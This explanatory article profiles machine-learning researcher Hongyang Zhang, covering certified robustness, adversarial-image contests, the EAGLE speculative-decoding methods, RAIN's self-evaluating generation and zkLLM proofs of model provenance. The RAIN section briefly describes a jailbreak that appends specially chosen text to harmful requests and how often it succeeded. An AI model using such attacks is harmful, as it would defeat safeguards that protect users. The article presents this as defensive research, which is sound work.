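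The bound also weakens as δ approaches 1, when the vote is almost unanimous, so smoothing can still work on small images. In their main experiment, Blum and colleagues used TRADES to train a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.12, and certified it at 2/255. About 99.98 per cent of an image's noisy copies have to agree to reach that limit. The network's certified accuracy was 62.6 per cent, against 60.8 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison, but its natural accuracy was lower, at 78.8 against 82.1 per cent. Robustness is harder to prove than to show in tests, where the original TRADES network keeps 53 per cent accuracy under strong attacks at about four times that limit, though without any guarantee.

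Another way around the theorem is to use more information than the score gap. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure how the base classifier behaves under a second noise distribution. Under assumptions they call mild, they certify a Euclidean radius of order √d, which would mean a constant limit per pixel. This is consistent with the Chicago result, which concerns guarantees that hold for every base classifier.

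Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension of the image before smoothing it. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes this approach.

Smoothing is still in use, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats it as the state of the art in certification because it works on large networks of any design. The amount of computation it needs is a serious drawback, however. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, smoothing has to run the network thousands to tens of thousands of times per image, so most studies have tested it on 1,000 images or fewer.

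### Contests from 2019 to 2021

Zhang lists first place in Google's Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge from January to December 2019. The scoreboard in Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* is consistent with this, but it is for the warm-up, in which models had to tell birds from bicycles under a fixed set of attacks. Zhang and Xin Li of Lehigh University entered a version of TRADES on 17 January 2019, while Zhang was still at Carnegie Mellon. It scored between 95 and 100 per cent on each test, where models could abstain on a fifth of the images. On 14 December, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100 per cent on every test.

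In 2021 his team won a contest in altering images to fool image classifiers, held with the computer vision conference CVPR. His teammates were Fangcheng Liu of Peking University and Chao Zhang, his former supervisor there. Human raters judged whether the altered images still looked right, and the team scored 2,210 points to the runner-up's 2,114, according to the organisers' report, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021).

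Sources differ on how many teams competed. Zhang's website gives 1,559 and Waterloo's profile 1,558, whereas Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from "around one hundred teams". The two larger team counts may include teams that registered but submitted nothing.

The biography for the 2021 talk also mentions a NeurIPS 2020 challenge on predicting the performance of trained networks on new data, but gives no rank for him.

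### The move to Waterloo

The organisers' report, which appeared in October 2021, gives Zhang's affiliation as "TTIC & University of Waterloo". He had the Waterloo job by then, but may not have started, since researchers sometimes list a new employer early. The first course on his website is from spring 2022, a term that begins in May at Waterloo. He probably started between late 2021 and May 2022, but neither his website nor the university's profile gives an exact date.

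He first taught two specialised graduate courses close to his research, Robustness of Machine Learning in spring 2022 and Security and Privacy of Machine Learning that autumn. Since 2023 he has taught Introduction to Machine Learning once a year in two sessions, most recently in spring 2026.

His website also lists a growing amount of work for conferences, where machine learning researchers publish most of their papers. An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends which to accept. Zhang first did this for AAAI 2021, while he was in Chicago, and has since done it for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three largest machine learning conferences. For ICML 2026 he was a senior area chair, supervising other area chairs. He is also an associate editor of three journals, including *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, which appointed him in November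 2025.

He reports that he was named a Top Area Chair at NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and an Outstanding Meta Reviewer at ICML 2025, and that the ICML award went to 19 people worldwide. These awards recognise careful handling of other people's papers rather than research.

### The Vector Institute

The Vector Institute appoints professors at Ontario's universities as either Faculty Affiliates or Faculty Members. In 2025 it promoted 13 affiliates, including Zhang, to Faculty Member. This brought the totals to 55 members and 106 affiliates, according to its announcement.

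Affiliates can take part in the institute's events and use its facilities and computers. Members also get desks for themselves and their research groups, dedicated research support, direct contact with companies, and priority on the institute's high-performance computers. They can supervise postdoctoral researchers at Vector. Priority on the computers is probably the most useful benefit for someone who works on large language models.

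The promotion did not change his post at Waterloo. In July 2025, the university still described him as an assistant professor in *Chengnian Sun and Hongyang Zhang receive Google Research Scholar Program funding* (2025), which reports that he and Sun each received a grant of US$60,000. His website, which lists a course from spring 2026, still describes him as a tenure-track assistant professor there, and Vector's profile lists the same post and his Vector membership.

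## What has his group at Waterloo produced, and with whom?

Zhang's SafeAI Lab describes its focus on its GitHub page as "making AI faster and safer". EAGLE is about speed, while RAIN and zkLLM are about safety. RAIN makes a language model's answers less harmful, and zkLLM proves which model produced an answer.

The lab's page lists no public members, so the papers are the best evidence of who works with Zhang. His most regular coauthors are Yuhui Li, Fangyun Wei of Microsoft Research and Chao Zhang of Peking University, who co-supervised Hongyang Zhang's master's degree. All three worked on RAIN and on every EAGLE paper. Li gives a Peking University student address on the EAGLE-3 paper and lists both Peking and Waterloo as affiliations. Yu Du, Wei and Hongyang Zhang wrote AnyTool (2024), which is about agents that choose among large numbers of software tools.

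Haochen Sun and Jason Li, both at Waterloo, wrote zkLLM with Zhang. Sun is a doctoral student there, but his supervisor is Xi He. In his CV, Sun dates his work with Zhang from September 2022 to April 2024.

### How speculative sampling works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to read all the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes per token. The processor spends much of its time waiting, so checking several tokens at once takes little longer than producing one. Speculative sampling, which other researchers introduced, takes advantage of this:

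1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens and records the probability q that it gave each one.
2. The large model reads the whole draft in one pass and computes its own probability p for each token.
3. Working from left to right, the program accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q).

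Suppose the text so far ends in "I", and the two models give these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Large model, p | Draft model, q | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| am | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| always | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| do | 0.1 | 0 | never drafted |

The draft model proposes "always" twice as often as it should, so the program rejects half of those proposals. Over many runs, it accepts "am" 40 per cent of the time and "always" 30 per cent, and draws a replacement in the other 30 per cent. The draft model gave "am" 0.2 too little and "do" 0.1 too little, so two thirds of the replacements are "am" and one third are "do". The totals are 60 per cent "am", 30 per cent "always" and 10 per cent "do", which exactly match the large model's probabilities.

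This works for any pair of models. If the target model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the program drafts and accepts that token with probability min(p, q) and picks it as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q). These add up to p, so a poor draft model wastes time but does not change the distribution of the text.

### The three versions of EAGLE

It is hard to find a draft model that is both fast and accurate. A smaller model from the same family may be too slow or may not exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *EAGLE* and found that using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 or Vicuna model to draft for the 13-billion-parameter version saved no time.

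EAGLE instead adds one small layer to the large model and reuses the large model's calculations. Just before choosing a token, a language model computes the probabilities from a vector of numbers called a *feature*. Features follow a more regular pattern than words, so EAGLE's draft model predicts the next feature, and the large model's final layer turns it into a token.

The next feature also depends on which token the program drew. After "I", the text could continue with "am" or "always", which lead to different features. EAGLE therefore gives the draft model the chosen token as well. On Vicuna 7B, drafting from tokens alone made generation 1.5 times as fast, drafting from features alone 1.9 times, and drafting from both 2.8 times.

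EAGLE also drafts a tree of alternatives, so if the large model rejects one token, another branch may still be usable. For Llama 2 70B, the first version was 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as ordinary generation. Training the extra layer took one or two days on four A100 GPUs.

The gain was only 1.5 times on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses two of its expert subnetworks for each token. Checking several tokens together can require more experts, which reduces the saving in memory reads.

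The first version used the same tree shape everywhere. *EAGLE-2* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) made the shape depend on the text. A second candidate for the next token is useful after "10+2", where the token is harder to guess, but not after "10+2=", where it is almost certainly "1".

The program chooses where to add branches by estimating how likely the large model is to accept each token, without running the large model. The draft model's confidence was a good estimate. Tokens with a confidence below 0.05 had an acceptance rate of about 0.04, and those above 0.95 had a rate of about 0.98. The program scores each branch by multiplying the confidences along it, then extends the branches with the highest scores. For example, a token with confidence 0.8 that follows one with 0.9 scores 0.72. This method needed no new training and made EAGLE 20 to 40 per cent faster.

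For the third version, the researchers tried training the draft model on more data, but this improved the original design little. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE-3*, attributed this to requiring the draft model to reproduce the large model's features, when only the final tokens matter. They dropped the requirement, but the draft model then became unreliable after its first token, because its later predictions build on its own earlier outputs and its training had not included such inputs. So they added its own outputs to the training inputs. They also gave it features from the lower, middle and upper layers of the large model instead of only the top.

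The EAGLE-3 paper compares the versions on five tasks: conversation, coding, mathematics, following instructions and summarising. The table shows the average speed-up over ordinary generation when the model always picks its most likely token.

| Method | Vicuna 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speculative sampling | 1.92× | not tested | not tested |
| EAGLE | 3.05× | not tested | not tested |
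| EAGLE-2 | 4.22× | 3.23× | 2.85× |
| EAGLE-3 | 5.51× | 4.44× | 4.12× |

The largest single speed-up was 6.5 times, for Vicuna 13B writing code, where fixed phrases make drafting easy. With random sampling, the gains are somewhat smaller, at 3.95 times for Llama 3.3 70B. The speed-up kept growing as the researchers increased the training data about eightfold. They call this a scaling law, although eightfold is a short range for such a claim.

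None of the three papers tests text quality, because the acceptance rule guarantees the same distribution. That is reasonable for the algorithm, but the proof does not cover programming errors or rounding.

### EAGLE in practice

These speed-ups are relative to a basic program that serves one request at a time. Companies use more efficient software and process many requests together, which leaves less idle capacity for checking drafts. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, therefore tested EAGLE-3 themselves, with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 GPU. For a single request, EAGLE-3 raised the speed from 158 to 373 tokens per second, a factor of 2.4. The factor was 4.4 in the paper's own test of the same model on the same conversation dataset. With 64 requests at once, the gain was 38 per cent. The first EAGLE slowed generation at several batch sizes of 24 or more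 requests.

On his website, Zhang credits a January 2024 release of the first EAGLE with a 6.5-fold speed-up. The figure probably comes from a test that combined EAGLE with compressed model weights and gpt-fast, an optimised program. Together they produced 160.4 tokens per second, against 24.5 for the basic program. But gpt-fast and compression reached 106.9 without EAGLE, so adding EAGLE made the system 1.5 times as fast.

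The SGLang team also merged EAGLE-3 into its software, according to the paper's acknowledgements. An engineer at the chipmaker AMD works on speeding up models with EAGLE-3 on the company's GPUs, according to AMD's *Larry Li* page. Zhang's own list of adopters is much longer and includes vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face, Intel and DeepSeek V3. "Adopted" may be too strong for DeepSeek V3, since the EAGLE-3 paper says only that EAGLE inspired a training technique in that model, which in turn inspired EAGLE-3.

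Double, a later method that looks up likely continuations and needs no training, speeds up Llama 3.3 70B by 5.3 times and significantly outperforms EAGLE-3, according to an abstract on the ACL Anthology's page for *Huan Li*. The EAGLE-3 paper's best result on that model was 4.79 times. The two papers may have used different hardware and tasks, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but avoiding a separately trained draft model is a clear practical advantage.

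### RAIN: a model that checks its own answers

Developers usually make a language model safer by training it further on examples or ratings of good behaviour (finetuning). *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters how it writes. The model proposes several short continuations of its answer and follows one of them. It then answers a multiple-choice question about whether the resulting text is harmful. The program scores "harmless" as +1 and "harmful" as −1, and it asks again with the options swapped in case the model is biased towards the letter A.

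The program then rewinds to where it started and tries again. It favours continuations that have scored well but also gives some weight to those it has rarely tried. After enough rounds, it keeps the continuation it has visited most often and moves on to the next part of the answer.

The researchers tested RAIN on sensitive questions from a public dataset, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmless. The last column shows how often the model judged harmfulness correctly; guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

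| Model | Harmless, ordinary generation | Harmless, with RAIN | Correct self-evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 97.0% | 81% |

So the method works much better when the model can already recognise a harmful answer. The 30B model stayed about as helpful as before, but generation took 4.4 times as long. The search is worth the extra time compared with the simpler approach of having the 30B model write 500 complete answers and choose the best itself, since only 88.1 per cent of the answers chosen that way were harmless.

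GPT-4's harmlessness ratings appear to have been reliable, since they were close to those of ten human evaluators. The evaluators rated 89.5 per cent of Llama 2 13B's ordinary answers harmless and 96.6 per cent of its answers with RAIN, while GPT-4's figures were 91.1 and 98.3 per cent.

RAIN also reduced the success of an attack that appends specially chosen text to a harmful request. On Vicuna 33B, the success rate fell from 94 to 19 per cent, but on Vicuna 7B only from 86 to 72 per cent. The attack did not adapt to RAIN, and Li and colleagues make no claim about attacks that do. An attacker who knew about the self-evaluation could try to fool that too, so I give these results less weight than those on ordinary questions.

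### zkLLM: proving which model gave an answer

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a zero-knowledge proof to let a regulator who tests a company's model over the internet verify that the answers come from that model. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The regulator needs it because the company could substitute a safer model during the inspection and may refuse to reveal the weights, which are valuable.

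The company first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a record that hides them but prevents the company from changing them later. The regulator then sends a prompt, and the company returns the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and there are efficient ways to prove such calculations. The regulator checks a random combination of the multiplications instead of repeating every one, and a wrong result would almost certainly fail this check. For steps that do not reduce to adding and multiplying, the company proves that every value it used appears in a public table of correct values.

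The proof of this uses a sum of fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the company's secret values are 2, 2 and 5. Then, for any number β,

1/(β+2) + 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+5) = 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+2) + 1/(β+5).

The numerators on the right count how often each table entry occurs. If one of the secret values were 7, the left side would contain 1/(β+7), and the two sides could be equal at only a few values of β, whatever the counts. The regulator picks β at random from an enormous range, so cheating almost never works. A GPU can also compute the sums in parallel, whereas earlier table methods worked largely in sequence.

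The hardest step is attention, the part of the model that weighs earlier tokens against each other. It uses the exponential function, and a table of every possible input would be far too large. zkLLM splits each input into digits and multiplies their exponentials, as in exp(−123) = exp(−100) × exp(−20) × exp(−3), so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand.

For Llama 2 13B with an input of 2,048 tokens, on one A100 GPU, the costs were:

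- 986 seconds to make the commitment, once per model;
- 803 seconds to produce each proof;
- about 4 seconds to check a proof, which takes up 188 kilobytes.

Rounding the model's numbers for the cryptography had almost no effect on how well it predicted text. Sun and colleagues estimate that zkLLM is about 50 times as fast as the earlier system zkML, and it handles models about ten times as large. But each proof takes more than 13 minutes, so the system is practical only for occasional audits, not for every customer's request. The proof also shows only where an answer came from, so the regulator still has to judge whether the answer is acceptable.

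Sun has since stopped working on the project. On his page about it, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, he says this was mainly because he could not finish the remaining engineering with only a few collaborators. He adds that the cryptography still takes much more computation than ordinary arithmetic, and that overcoming this would require "revolutionary advancements in cryptography". He also reports that zkDL, a companion system that proves a company carried out training correctly, took about a minute per training step for a network with 10 million parameters.

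Other researchers have continued this work. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Yijun Sun and colleagues present a later system for the same task and describe existing ones as either unable to handle language models or very inefficient. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts currently deter a provider from secretly switching to a cheaper model. The zkLLM paper suggested that proving the training of a large language model might be impractical, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a method for it.

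### World models and work from 2026

Zhang is also a coauthor of *The Matrix* (2024), a world model that generates video of unlimited length and responds to a user's controls at 8 to 16 frames per second. His website calls it the first to combine unlimited length with real-time control, but the paper's comparison lists other systems with both features. The paper claims more narrowly that the model is the first to combine them with high visual quality and the ability to generalise to real-world scenes.

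In February 2026, Zhang announced one paper at ICLR and one at CVPR. His Vector Institute profile lists a 2026 paper on TrustGen, a set of tests of how trustworthy generative models are. The paper has more than 60 authors, so it is weak evidence of his own group's direction.

### Awards since 2023

In 2023, Zhang received an Amazon Research Award and the Yunfan Award of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. AAAI, an international association for AI research, chose him for its 2024 New Faculty Highlights programme, where he gave a talk on safe and efficient language models. He received the Google Research Scholar Award in 2025. The dates are from his website and Vector's profile, neither of which lists the projects that Amazon and Google funded.

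He also lists TRADES as one of the ten most influential ICML papers of 2019 to 2024, a ranking based on Google Scholar's citation data. His biography on Underline, which hosts conference talks, ranks the paper 13th of 6,729 by citations for 2018 to 2023.

### What he has said about AI safety

Zhang's clearest public statement on the harms of machine learning is in his University of Waterloo profile, which says the technology may cause "inadvertent or even malicious harm" to particular groups or to the whole population. Its examples are adversarial attacks, outliers and noise. The profile also says that he and others have designed algorithms that withstand such problems in theory and in tests.

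In the zkLLM paper, he and his coauthors also argue that practical tools for checking language models have become crucial as laws on the models become stricter. They want such checks to protect companies' intellectual property as well.

In 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Safety by the People, for the People" at the University of Hong Kong and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. His website gives only the title, which could refer to anything from public oversight to volunteers testing models. Neither the profile nor the zkLLM paper takes a position on whether advanced AI could escape human control or whether its development should slow down.
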